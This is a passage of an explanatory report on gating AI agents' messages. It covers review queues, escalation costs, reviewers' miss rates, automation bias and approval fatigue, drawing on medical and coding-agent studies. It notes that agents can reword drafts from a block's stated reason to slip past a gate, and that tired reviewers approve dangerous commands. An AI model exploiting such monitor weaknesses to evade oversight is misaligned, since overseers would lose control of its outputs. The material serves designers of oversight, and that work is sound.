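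The harm from a wrongful block depends on what happens next. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the block and tries another way, so Anthropic counts the harm of a false positive as a single retry. A message gate can do the same by sending a rejected draft back for revision, so the customer waits a few seconds longer but still gets an answer.

Retries also give a bad message more chances to get through. If the gate misses 17% of bad drafts and an agent submits three bad drafts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%, assuming independent errors. The real chance could be lower, because an assessor tends to repeat its verdict on similar drafts, or higher, because the agent can use the stated reason for a block to reword its next draft. Auto mode stops the agent and asks a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A refund desk would probably want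 a lower limit, since an agent that has twice tried to promise $400 is unlikely to have the right amount on its third attempt.

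## Queues for human review: who waits and for how long

Human review works only if someone is free to answer. A reviewer can read a limited number of messages an hour, so the operator has to decide which messages to send for review and which of those should go first.

### When a review is worth its cost

Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition, gives a rule for when a classifier should decline to decide. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains, it should abstain when the expected cost of deciding exceeds the cost of abstaining. For a gate, abstaining means escalating. In the notation of the cost rule for thresholds, the gate should escalate when:

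min(p × C_miss, (1 − p) × C_block) > C_review

The gate should escalate a draft to a person when a review costs less than the expected cost of either automatic decision, releasing or blocking. Suppose a review costs the refund desk $2, releasing a false promise costs $400 and wrongly blocking a draft costs $4. If a draft has a 10% chance of containing a false promise, releasing it costs $40 on average, blocking it costs $3.60 and reviewing it costs $2, so the gate should escalate it. At these costs, the gate should release drafts with a risk below 0.5%, block those above 50% and escalate the rest.

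If a review cost more than $3.96, this desk should never escalate, because one of the automatic decisions would always be cheaper. Human review is hard to justify when wrongly blocking an output does little harm.

If both kinds of error are weighted equally and a review is weighted a fifth as much, outputs go to human review when the classifier's probability is between 20% and 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this example to show that the classifier doesn't need exact probabilities. Scores of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, so poor calibration matters mainly near the two boundaries.

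Chow's rule treats the cost of a review as fixed. In a real queue, each review also delays the messages behind it.

### Why a nearly full queue is slow

Let λ be the number of messages that arrive for review per hour and μ the number that one reviewer can handle. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from escalation to verdict is:

T = 1/(μ − λ)

With 60 reviews and 50 arrivals an hour, the average wait, T, is 6 minutes, including one minute for the review itself. With 58 arrivals, it is 30 minutes. In this model, one message in 20 takes more than three times the average, or over 90 minutes in the busier case.

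The model assumes that:

- messages arrive independently, at a steady average rate
- review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution)
- one reviewer works without breaks and takes messages in order of arrival
- every message stays in the queue until the reviewer gets to it
- the queue has been running long enough to settle down

Real queues are often worse. If a billing fault charges 300 customers twice, their messages will arrive together.

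A small change in the threshold can overload the reviewer. Suppose the agents write 1,000 messages an hour, the gate escalates the riskiest 5%, and the reviewer can handle 60 an hour. If the operator lowers the threshold so that 5.8% are escalated, the average time from escalation to decision rises from 6 minutes to 30. At 7%, the backlog grows by about ten messages an hour. After an eight-hour shift, about 80 messages are waiting, and a new one will take about 80 minutes. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which describes a design for enforcing rules on agents as they run, concludes that an operator can't choose an escalation rule without also considering staffing.

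Besanson also gives a formula for several reviewers who share a queue. With 58 arrivals an hour, a second reviewer would cut the average time from 30 minutes to about 1.3. Each reviewer would then be idle about half the time, and that spare time keeps the queue short.

Uneven review times also lengthen the wait. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the average wait before a review starts:

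W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, m is the average review time and c² is the variance of review times divided by m². In the simple model c² is 1, so with 50 arrivals an hour the wait is 5 minutes. If 19 out of 20 reviews take 30 seconds and the other takes ten and a half minutes, the average is still one minute, but the wait rises to about 14 minutes.

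Undetected errors can lengthen waits if they come back as complaints to the same staff. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI drafts cut the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but waits still grew longer at low and moderate workloads because a few undetected errors took hours to fix.

### Escalating less when the queue is long

A better escalation rule therefore depends on the length of the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) proves, in its model, that the cost of one more escalation never falls as the queue grows. For each level of confidence, the best policy escalates only while the queue is shorter than some limit. At the refund desk, reviewing a draft with a 1% risk saves $1.96 compared with the best automatic decision, while reviewing one with a 40% risk saves $0.40. The gate might escalate the 1% draft even with several messages waiting, but the 40% draft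 only when the reviewer is free.

Weighing the delay to others can reduce checking when it is most needed. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate that a reviewer who does so should check a draft only if its risk exceeds θ/(κK), where θ is the value of the reviewer's time, including the delay to others, κ is how quickly checking removes errors, and K is the harm from an error that gets through. When they made risky drafts more common, the queue became more congested and this threshold rose from about 11% to 33%. Their model releases unchecked drafts. A gate can instead block the riskiest of them, which is safer but withholds more good messages.

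*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) finds that if cases arrive too often and the model has become too unreliable, no escalation policy can maintain safety standards without an endlessly growing queue. Hiring more reviewers may only postpone this. Naito calculates in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) that if the reviewing workload grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity covers 2.6 years of growth. Naito has patent offices and academic journals in mind, where anyone can submit work, but the arithmetic also applies to a company whose agents' output grows faster than its staff.

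### Reviews that also teach the classifier

In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) study a social media platform with a limited number of reviewers. When a post arrives, an algorithm decides whether to leave it up and whether to put it in the review queue. When a reviewer is free, the algorithm picks the next post to review. The algorithm can use each post's type, such as text or video, but only a reviewer can tell how harmful the post is.

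The algorithm tries to keep three losses low:

- Classification loss comes from misjudging a type, for instance by leaving up videos that are mostly harmful.
- Idiosyncrasy loss comes from differences within a type. Even if the algorithm knows that most videos are harmful, removing them all also removes some good ones.
- Delay loss builds up while a post waits, because a harmful post may stay visible or a good one hidden.

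Sending more posts to reviewers reduces idiosyncrasy loss but increases delay loss. When the algorithm already knows how harm varies within each type, it sends a post for review if:

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

Here r is the expected harm per period under the better automatic decision, ℓ is the number of periods in which people will view the post, Q is the number of posts of that type already waiting, and β controls how readily the algorithm uses reviewers. If β is 0.01, r is 0.5 and ℓ is 10,000, the algorithm keeps adding posts of that type to the queue until more than 50 are waiting.

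In practice, the algorithm has to learn r from the reviewers' decisions, so each review settles a case and provides a training example. If reviewers see only the posts that the algorithm selects, the examples are biased because they leave out its mistakes on the posts it didn't select.

Lykouris and Weng construct a case in which an algorithm that always reviews the content type with the longer queue keeps choosing text over video. Half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but text stays visible 96 times as long. With high probability, nobody ever reviews a video, so the algorithm never learns that videos are usually harmful and leaves them all up. This happens even though the algorithm is designed to overestimate the value of reviewing types it has little data on.

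Their solution is a second queue with room for one post, which reviewers always take first. The algorithm uses this queue for types of post that it can't yet confidently classify as mostly harmful or mostly harmless. A refund desk has a similar problem if it escalates only messages with a dollar sign, because it will never learn about false promises of "four hundred dollars". It could also escalate a small random sample of the messages it would otherwise release.

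The guarantee bounds the algorithm's extra loss compared with an ideal policy that has the same number of reviewers but no delays and is given each type's harm level. When the algorithm is also given the harm levels, this bound grows with the square root of the longest time a post stays relevant. If that time becomes 100 times as long, the bound grows about tenfold, whereas the loss from reviewing everything or nothing can grow a hundredfold. Having to learn the harm levels adds a loss per period that shrinks the longer the system runs.

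The algorithm doesn't guarantee any particular waiting time or error rate. It also assumes that reviewers are always right and that the platform knows how long each post will stay relevant. In a simulation where the number of reviewers alternated between nine and two, the algorithm's extra loss stayed close to zero, while five policies that ignored the queue did much worse.

### Facebook's simulated queues

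Facebook's researchers used simulation because arrivals of review jobs and staffing changed too much for the standard queueing formulas. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that replays past review jobs along with reviewers' schedules, skills and review times. Managers can use it to test a change before making it.

In one example, reviewers in Texas take over a queue from colleagues in India and the Philippines. The Texas team has 1,660 hours available, and its work rises by only 3%, from 1,601 hours to 1,653. The share of time the reviewers are busy goes from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to a decision rises about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343. The formula 1/(μ − λ) predicts roughly an eightfold increase, so it gives a fair idea of the danger even though its assumptions don't hold. Makhijani and colleagues disguised some of their data and say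 their plots show only the direction of effects, so the exact figures shouldn't be taken as Facebook's real waiting times.

Both studies concern social media posts, but the effects of a nearly full queue and the bias from reviewing only selected cases also apply to agents' messages. Waiting has different consequences, because people can see a post while it waits for review, whereas a gate hides an escalated message. The delay prevents a harmful message from doing damage while it is in the queue, but it also keeps a good message from helping the customer. Reviewers also have no view count to help them judge how urgent a message to one customer is.

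### Which message should go first

Reviewing the most severe cases first makes sense on social media, where more people see a harmful post every minute it stays up. That reason mostly doesn't apply when the gate holds a message until someone reviews it. A draft that wrongly offers a customer $5,000 can wait safely, although the customer still needs an answer.

Suppose three messages are waiting, in this order of arrival:

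- an offer of $5,000 to settle a complaint, which takes 6 minutes to review and costs the customer 30 cents per minute of delay
- a notice of a $40 refund, which takes 1 minute and costs 10 cents per minute
- instructions for stopping a payment that is about to go out, which take 2 minutes and cost $1 per minute

| Order of review | Settlement done after | Refund done after | Payment done after | Total cost of delay |
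|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 6 min | 7 min | 9 min | $11.50 |
| Largest sum at risk first (settlement, payment, refund) | 6 min | 9 min | 8 min | $10.70 |
| Most urgent for the user, relative to review time (payment, refund, settlement) | 9 min | 3 min | 2 min | $5.00 |

The last order ranks messages by the harm a minute's delay would do, divided by the review time. It minimizes the total harm from delay, but the operator has to estimate how urgent each message is. First come, first served needs no estimates, is easy to explain to customers, and prevents an agent from moving its message ahead by calling it urgent. If all kinds of message take equally long to review on average, changing the order affects who waits but not the average wait.

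Under strict priorities, a steady supply of urgent messages can keep routine ones waiting indefinitely. Makhijani and colleagues tested a formula that scores each job by its estimated chance of needing especially fast handling, plus α times a value that grows with its waiting time. As they raised α, urgent jobs took longer, but fewer jobs overall missed their deadlines.

Another option is to reserve a share of reviews for each group of queues. In one set of simulations, strict ranking led to more valuable reviews when reviewers were scarce, while a 60:40 split did better when there were more reviewers.

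### Messages that go stale or arrive out of order

A message can become false while it waits. "Your subscription renews tomorrow" is wrong if the reviewer approves it two days later. The coordinator can store an expiry time with each message and recheck amounts and dates against the records just before release. If something has changed, the agent should write a new draft.

Besanson's design also puts a time limit on the review. In one example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager, and the system refuses it if the manager hasn't decided by then. Besanson argues that approving it by default would make escalation meaningless whenever reviewers are busy.

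A time limit stops the queue from growing forever, but only because some messages expire unread. Suppose a single reviewer handles 60 messages an hour, and a message expires if the reviewer hasn't started it within ten minutes. Under the simple model's other assumptions, about 3% of messages expire at 50 arrivals an hour, 7% at 58 and 17% at 70. An operator who looks only at the average wait would miss this, because messages expire before their waits become long.

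Messages in the same conversation can also overtake each other. Suppose the billing agent promises $400, and the gate escalates the message. The agent notices the mistake and writes, "Sorry, the correct amount is $40." The gate releases the correction at once because the amount matches the ledger. If a reviewer later approves the first message by mistake, the customer reads the promise of $400 after the correction.

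The coordinator can prevent this by numbering the messages in each conversation and holding later ones until it has dealt with the earlier ones. Each escalation then also delays the messages behind it. If the gate escalates 5% of messages independently, about 40% of ten-message conversations will have at least one hold. It would help to show the reviewer all the pending messages in a conversation together, so that the reviewer could drop the wrong promise and release only the correct amount.

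### Whether agents keep working

In Besanson's design, the agent stops while it waits for a decision, so it can't add to the queue or build further steps on a message that a reviewer may reject. With 20 agents, the queue can never hold more than 20 messages. But a customer who asked about both a refund and her password has to wait for the password answer until someone has reviewed the refund.

An agent that keeps working can answer the password question, but it may also act as if the customer had received the held message. It might close her case on the assumption that she knows about the refund. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on the held message, and to record the message as pending until the customer gets it. If the reviewer edits the text, the agent needs the edited version. Besanson's design also runs edited actions through the automatic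 checks again, since a reviewer can introduce a new error.

When the queue gets too long, the coordinator can slow the agents down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking how long requests have waited. If the workload exceeds the limit, the system should add delays, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

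An operator can also reduce escalations by telling the agents the gate's rules in advance. Besanson suggests that halving escalations this way can help an overloaded system more than hiring can. In the example with 58 arrivals an hour, halving escalations would cut the average time from 30 minutes to 1.9. A second reviewer would cut it to 1.3 minutes, but a salary costs much more than better instructions.

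## What human reviewers catch and miss

In tests, human reviewers often approve messages with serious errors, even when checking messages is their only task. Lykouris and Weng's algorithm for review queues, however, assumes that reviewers are always right.

Biro and colleagues published one such test in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Many American patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and more than 100 health systems use AI to help clinicians answer. The researchers gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-written drafts, and asked them to edit each draft before "sending" it. Four drafts contained planted errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

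- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the four faulty drafts. Each error got past at least 13 of them, and only one physician corrected all four drafts.

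Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in. An operator who treats edits as a sign of careful review would therefore be too optimistic.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 good drafts may have made them less vigilant. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes they would have made writing on their own. It was also small, and the replies did not go to real patients. But the miss rate was two thirds, so physicians could do much better in practice and still miss many errors.

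### What clinicians do with drafts at work

Clinicians with real patients seem much less willing to use AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyses audit logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system improved the instructions to the model.

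Other hospitals had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports rates of 12% to 20% in several live trials. In one of those trials, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

Low use doesn't prove that clinicians were catching errors. The New York system produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. Physicians there also preferred shorter drafts, so length alone may have discouraged use. A clinician can also ignore a draft and write a new reply, which is often quicker than checking someone else's text. A reviewer at an output gate usually has to decide on the draft, so the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment are probably a closer comparison.

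AI drafts of replies to patients saved little time. Replies in New York went out 6.76% faster, or about 20 seconds sooner according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Reviewing and editing the drafts may cancel out some of that.

### A physician at the end of the gate

Google's g-AMIE comes closer to a complete output gate. AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is a research system that interviews patients by text chat and proposes diagnoses. The "g" stands for guardrails. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe how it works:

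1. A dialogue agent asks the patient about symptoms and medical history.
2. A guardrail agent checks each reply before the patient sees it. It looks for individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient, and revises the reply if it finds any.
3. After the conversation, another agent writes a clinical note and a draft message with a diagnosis and next steps.
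4. A physician reads the transcript, note and draft, edits them, and either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The guardrail agent can revise a reply at most three times, which keeps the chat from becoming too slow. An operator who copies this limit also has to decide what to do with a reply that still contains advice after the third revision.

The test used actors as patients in 60 scenarios. In a randomised comparison, they went through each scenario with g-AMIE, with an early-career physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to avoid giving advice, and they wrote their own notes and messages. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the results without knowing whether a person or g-AMIE had produced them. Independent physicians rated the conversations, the drafts and the reviewers' decisions.

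| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations with no advice given | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Draft messages accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Scenarios in which edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20% |
| Final result rated good overall | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The automated part of the gate worked fairly well. The evaluators found no case where g-AMIE had definitely given advice, and the doubtful cases were mild. In one, it told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. The early-career physicians did worse, perhaps because they are used to telling patients what they think. Before any reviewer had approved the plan, one told a pregnant patient on epilepsy medication that she needed blood work to adjust the dose.

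These leak rates are uncertain because only one person judged each conversation, and people disagree about what counts as advice. When three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier conversations, they agreed 80% of the time. The model behind the guardrail agent matched the final labels in about 96% of cases. That figure probably makes the task look easier than it is, because Vedadi and colleagues took the final labels from the two students who agreed most.

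The human part of the gate is harder to assess. Reviewers accepted 93.3% of messages, but this figure includes messages they had edited and doesn't show whether accepting them was right. The independent physicians rated the reviewers' decisions as good in only 50.0% of g-AMIE's scenarios, compared with 40.0% and 28.3% for the two clinician groups. The physicians thought the reviewer had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE's scenarios.

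Reviewers' edits made g-AMIE's diagnosis worse in 13 of the 60 scenarios (21.7%) and better in 4. This may be partly because its diagnoses were already good, which left more room to harm them than improve them. An automated rater rated g-AMIE's top diagnosis correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% and 53.3% for the clinicians. The reviewers also had no training in this unusual task, and physicians often disagree about what a good note should contain.

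The reviewers were better at checking g-AMIE's notes against the transcript. The notes sometimes contained invented or misreported details, and Vedadi and colleagues found that the reviewers consistently corrected them. The screen showed the full transcript next to the note, so a reviewer could check whether a patient had mentioned a symptom. It is much harder to judge from a transcript whether a diagnosis is right.

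*For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports a similar success with software-transcribed notes, where human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Transcription errors are relatively easy to correct because someone said the right words. The paper adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot. This fits the ketoacidosis case, where only 5 of Biro and colleagues' 20 physicians noticed that the draft had left out the danger.

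Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing g-AMIE's work than physicians in an earlier study spent on full consultations by text. The comparison is rough because the studies also differed in other ways. In interviews, physicians said the editing was mentally demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long. Some wanted more options than sending the message or requesting a follow-up, such as calling the patient or ordering a test.

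g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model, and a current one would probably write better drafts. That wouldn't necessarily make the reviewers more useful, since mistakes might be harder to notice if they became rarer and subtler.

### Watching a conversation live

A physician can also watch the conversation as it happens, as in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), which tested AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic. The patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version was allowed to suggest possible diagnoses, which it told patients to discuss with their doctor.

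A physician followed every conversation by video call and screen sharing, with instructions to stop it in any of four situations:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant emotional distress because of the AI
- a potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

Patients saw AMIE's replies at the same time as the supervisor, so this kind of live supervision isn't an output gate. The supervisor could interrupt the chat or correct it in a conversation afterwards, but couldn't stop a patient from reading a bad reply. Live supervision also takes a physician's full attention for every chat, whereas g-AMIE's reviewers could work later and faster.

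No supervisor stopped any of the 100 conversations. This is good evidence that stops would be uncommon for similar patients under the same conditions. If 3% of conversations led to a stop, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be 0.97^100, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably below 3%.

But the rate of stops doesn't capture every error. Supervisors also spoke up in three conversations without stopping them. One checked for symptoms of a possible emergency, one clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's claim that an operation that had already happened was still to come.

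The figure also depends on how much the supervisors noticed, which nobody measured. If they recognised only a third of the conversations they should have stopped, like the physicians who caught a third of Biro and colleagues' faulty drafts, the data would be compatible with up to about 9% of conversations deserving a stop. The supervisors probably did better, since they had a narrower task and watched one patient at a time, but the study included no planted errors to test them.

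The study also excluded higher-risk patients, including people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or needed emergency care. Participants knew that a physician was watching, which may have discouraged them from trying to mislead AMIE. An absence of stops under these conditions is weak evidence of what would happen without supervision.

A human check can also fail because nobody carries it out. The patients' own doctors were supposed to receive AMIE's transcript and summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, the doctor reported having had no chance to review them. The clinic emailed the transcripts because AMIE wasn't connected to its records system, so better software might fix much of this problem.

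### Dangerous commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published a much larger test of human review, using commands instead of messages. It hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent, Claude Code, which asked their permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

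143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Anthropic's two-stage automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length.

The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only 6 of those. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

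Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. It doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in this experiment, which matters because a reviewer who blocks everything would score 100%. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what, and had no project of their own to protect. Ji and colleagues found that the classifier can do much worse than 89% on tasks with vague limits. Still, these limitations can't easily account for 910 of 1,053 people approving a clearly dangerous command.

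Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and some may have chosen manual approval because their work was risky.

The results for commands don't transfer directly to messages. A reviewer can read everything a customer will read, but may not be able to tell what a short command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Permission requests also interrupt developers who want to finish something else, while reviewing messages is a support desk reviewer's job.

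Messages are harder to review in other ways. The commands in Anthropic's test were clearly dangerous, but a false refund notice looks exactly like a true one. A reviewer who reads "A refund of $400 is due" has no reason to object without checking the ledger. Neither 13.6% nor a figure close to 100% is a reasonable expectation for a refund desk.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission (following wrong advice) from errors of omission (missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it). At a gate, a reviewer might approve a wrong amount because the agent wrote it confidently, or read only the sentence that the guard model highlighted and miss a false promise in the next one.

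Wrong advice can change the mind of an expert who was right. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then received an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times. In 29 cases this corrected a mistake, but in 38 (about 7% of all assessments) it replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make these wrong changes more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

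Approval fatigue is the loss of care that comes from approving too many requests. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate is partly justified, but it also gets people used to approving.

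Tired users may stop reviewing altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and how users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the software to approve actions automatically.

Both problems arise because people have limited attention and give less of it to a system that usually works, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). They need somewhat different remedies, though. A shorter queue should reduce fatigue, but a fresh reviewer can still trust a wrong draft. Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

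### How good a reviewer has to be

Reviewers' mistakes change the calculation of when to escalate a message. The refund desk's $2 covers only the review itself, but if the reviewer misses a share m of bad messages, the full cost of a review is:

C_review + p × m × C_miss

At the refund desk, a review costs $2, releasing a false promise costs $400 and wrongly blocking a draft costs $4. If a draft has a 10% chance of containing a false promise, blocking it costs $3.60 on average. Sending it to a perfect reviewer costs $2, but sending it to one who misses two thirds of false promises costs $28.67 on average, because the missed promises reach the customer.

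If the reviewer misses 10% of false promises, the range of risks worth escalating shrinks from 0.5–50% to about 0.6–4.5%. If the reviewer misses half or more, escalating is not the best option at any risk level, even if the reviewer never rejects a good draft. The desk would do better to block suspicious drafts automatically and have the agent write new ones.

If wrongly blocking a good message costs $100 instead of $4, even a reviewer who misses two thirds of false promises is worth using for drafts with a risk between 1.5% and about 27%. An operator therefore needs to know what share of errors its reviewers catch before deciding what to send them.

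### Sending reviewers fewer messages

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that escalating more can make a system less safe, because a reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless actions may approve a harmful one out of habit. The number of bad messages that reviewers stop is:

bad messages × share escalated × share of those that reviewers catch

Suppose 10 of 1,000 messages are bad. If the gate escalates the riskiest 50, including 8 of the bad ones, a fresh reviewer who catches 60% of those stops about five. If the gate escalates all 1,000, a tired reviewer who catches 30% of the bad ones stops three. These catch rates are invented, and real ones might fall more slowly, but Anthropic's drop from 17% to 5% shows the effect can be large.

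Developers can reduce the number of approval requests by confining an agent to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and automatically approving its actions there. Anthropic reported 84% fewer permission prompts with this approach, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). It works only if the developer sets the sandbox's limits correctly. A message gate could similarly use its fixed rule to automatically approve replies without amounts, dates or promises.

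The 84% measures how much reviewers' work fell and doesn't show whether they review what is left any better. The evidence for asking people about larger decisions is more direct but still limited. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may be wrong or unwelcome more often. At a support desk, the reviewer could approve the agent's proposed solution to a customer's problem instead of each message about it, and a fixed rule could then check that the messages match the solution.

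Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This may be consistent with its results, because reviewing one important change a week is different from responding to the fiftieth prompt of the day.

### What to put on the reviewer's screen

More information can help reviewers, but it can also make wrong answers more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's advice had a supporting citation, the rate at which physicians adopted correct advice rose from 34% to 77%, but the rate at which they resisted incorrect advice fell from 92% to 35%.

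So citations made the physicians more trusting in general without helping them tell good advice from bad. Explanations can also fail to protect against bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A refund notice probably meets this condition. If the screen shows the ledger entry next to the amount in the draft, the reviewer can compare $40 with $400 in a second. A paragraph from the agent explaining why $400 is fair would probably do more harm than good. g-AMIE's transcript seems to have helped reviewers in the same way as the ledger entry, by letting them check the draft against what the patient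 had said.

In tests, having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. The reviewer could look up the correct refund and type the amount before the draft appears, and software could then compare it with the amount in the draft. This is practical for a single fact, but for a whole reply it would mean writing the message from scratch. Deciding first also isn't a complete solution, because the pathologists who switched to a wrong answer had already given their own estimate.

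Better drafts leave reviewers with less to fix. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that adapting drafts to the way each physician writes improved accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26%. But as Biro and colleagues point out, people tend to become more complacent as a system becomes more reliable.

Another option is to add a second reviewer. Vedadi and colleagues note that having several people read the same scan improves accuracy in radiology but takes considerably more work. If two reviewers each missed two thirds of the errors independently, together they would still miss 44%. In practice they would probably miss more, because physicians are likely to miss the same errors.

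### Testing the reviewers

An operator can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by putting drafts with known errors in the queue, as Biro and colleagues did in their experiment. The operator needs this catch rate to decide whether escalation is worthwhile, but can't calculate it from ordinary review records because they don't show how many errors the reviewers missed.

Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble real ones. A reviewer who catches every draft that promises a million dollars may still miss a $400 refund that should be $40. The coordinator also has to withhold planted drafts even if the reviewer approves them, or customers will receive false promises.

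Measuring a reviewer's catch rate takes a fair number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 10 of 30, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. Pooling results from several reviewers gives a better estimate, but hides differences between them.

Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making mistakes less rare, but neither Biro and colleagues nor Anthropic tested this. Both used planted cases only to measure reviewers' performance. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, more than a fifth of the drafts contained an error and physicians still missed most of the errors, so making errors more common may not be enough.

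The tests also take up reviewers' time. One planted draft for every 20 real messages would overload a reviewer who can handle 60 messages an hour and already gets 58.

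## Withholding, rewriting or retracting a message, and what the user is told

When a reviewer or an automated assessor rejects a draft, such as the billing agent's promise of $400 instead of $40, the customer is still waiting for an answer. The gate can respond in at least six ways.

| What the gate does | What the customer gets | What the agent should learn | What the log should add |
|---|---|---|---|
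| Returns the draft for revision | "A refund of $40 is due", a little later | What was wrong with the draft | Every draft and every objection |
| Redacts a passage | "A refund of [removed] is due" | Which words she didn't get | The text before and after |
| Sends a stock reply | "Sorry, I can't help with that" | That she got the stock reply | The reply and the reason for it |
| Withholds the draft with notice | "We're checking a reply about your refund" | That she got only the notice | The notice and any appeal |
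| Withholds the draft silently | Nothing | That she got nothing | The fact that she got no notice |
| Retracts the text after display | The promise of $400, then a gap or a correction | What she may have read | What her screen showed, and for how long |

The coordinator should normally tell the agent what happened, unless the operator suspects the agent of following an attacker's instructions.

### Sending the draft back

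Revision is usually best for the customer, who gets a correct answer after a short delay. It works better if the agent is told what to fix. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) gives the example of an agent about to publish a report containing personal identifiers. Normal feedback identifies the prohibited disclosure and recommends removing the identifiers. For comparison, the study uses empty feedback, which has no explanation, policy information, suggested action or risk score.

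*LEANGUARD* (2026) tested whether agents benefit from being told why a tool call was blocked, using simulated customer-service tasks. Agents that received reasons recovered from more denials than agents that received only a refusal. Among agents that recovered, however, those given reasons were no more likely to complete the task (72.9%) than those given only a refusal (76.5%, 26 of 34). About 35% of agents that never recovered completed the task, with or without reasons. Feedback therefore seems to help agents get past the check but not to improve their later work.

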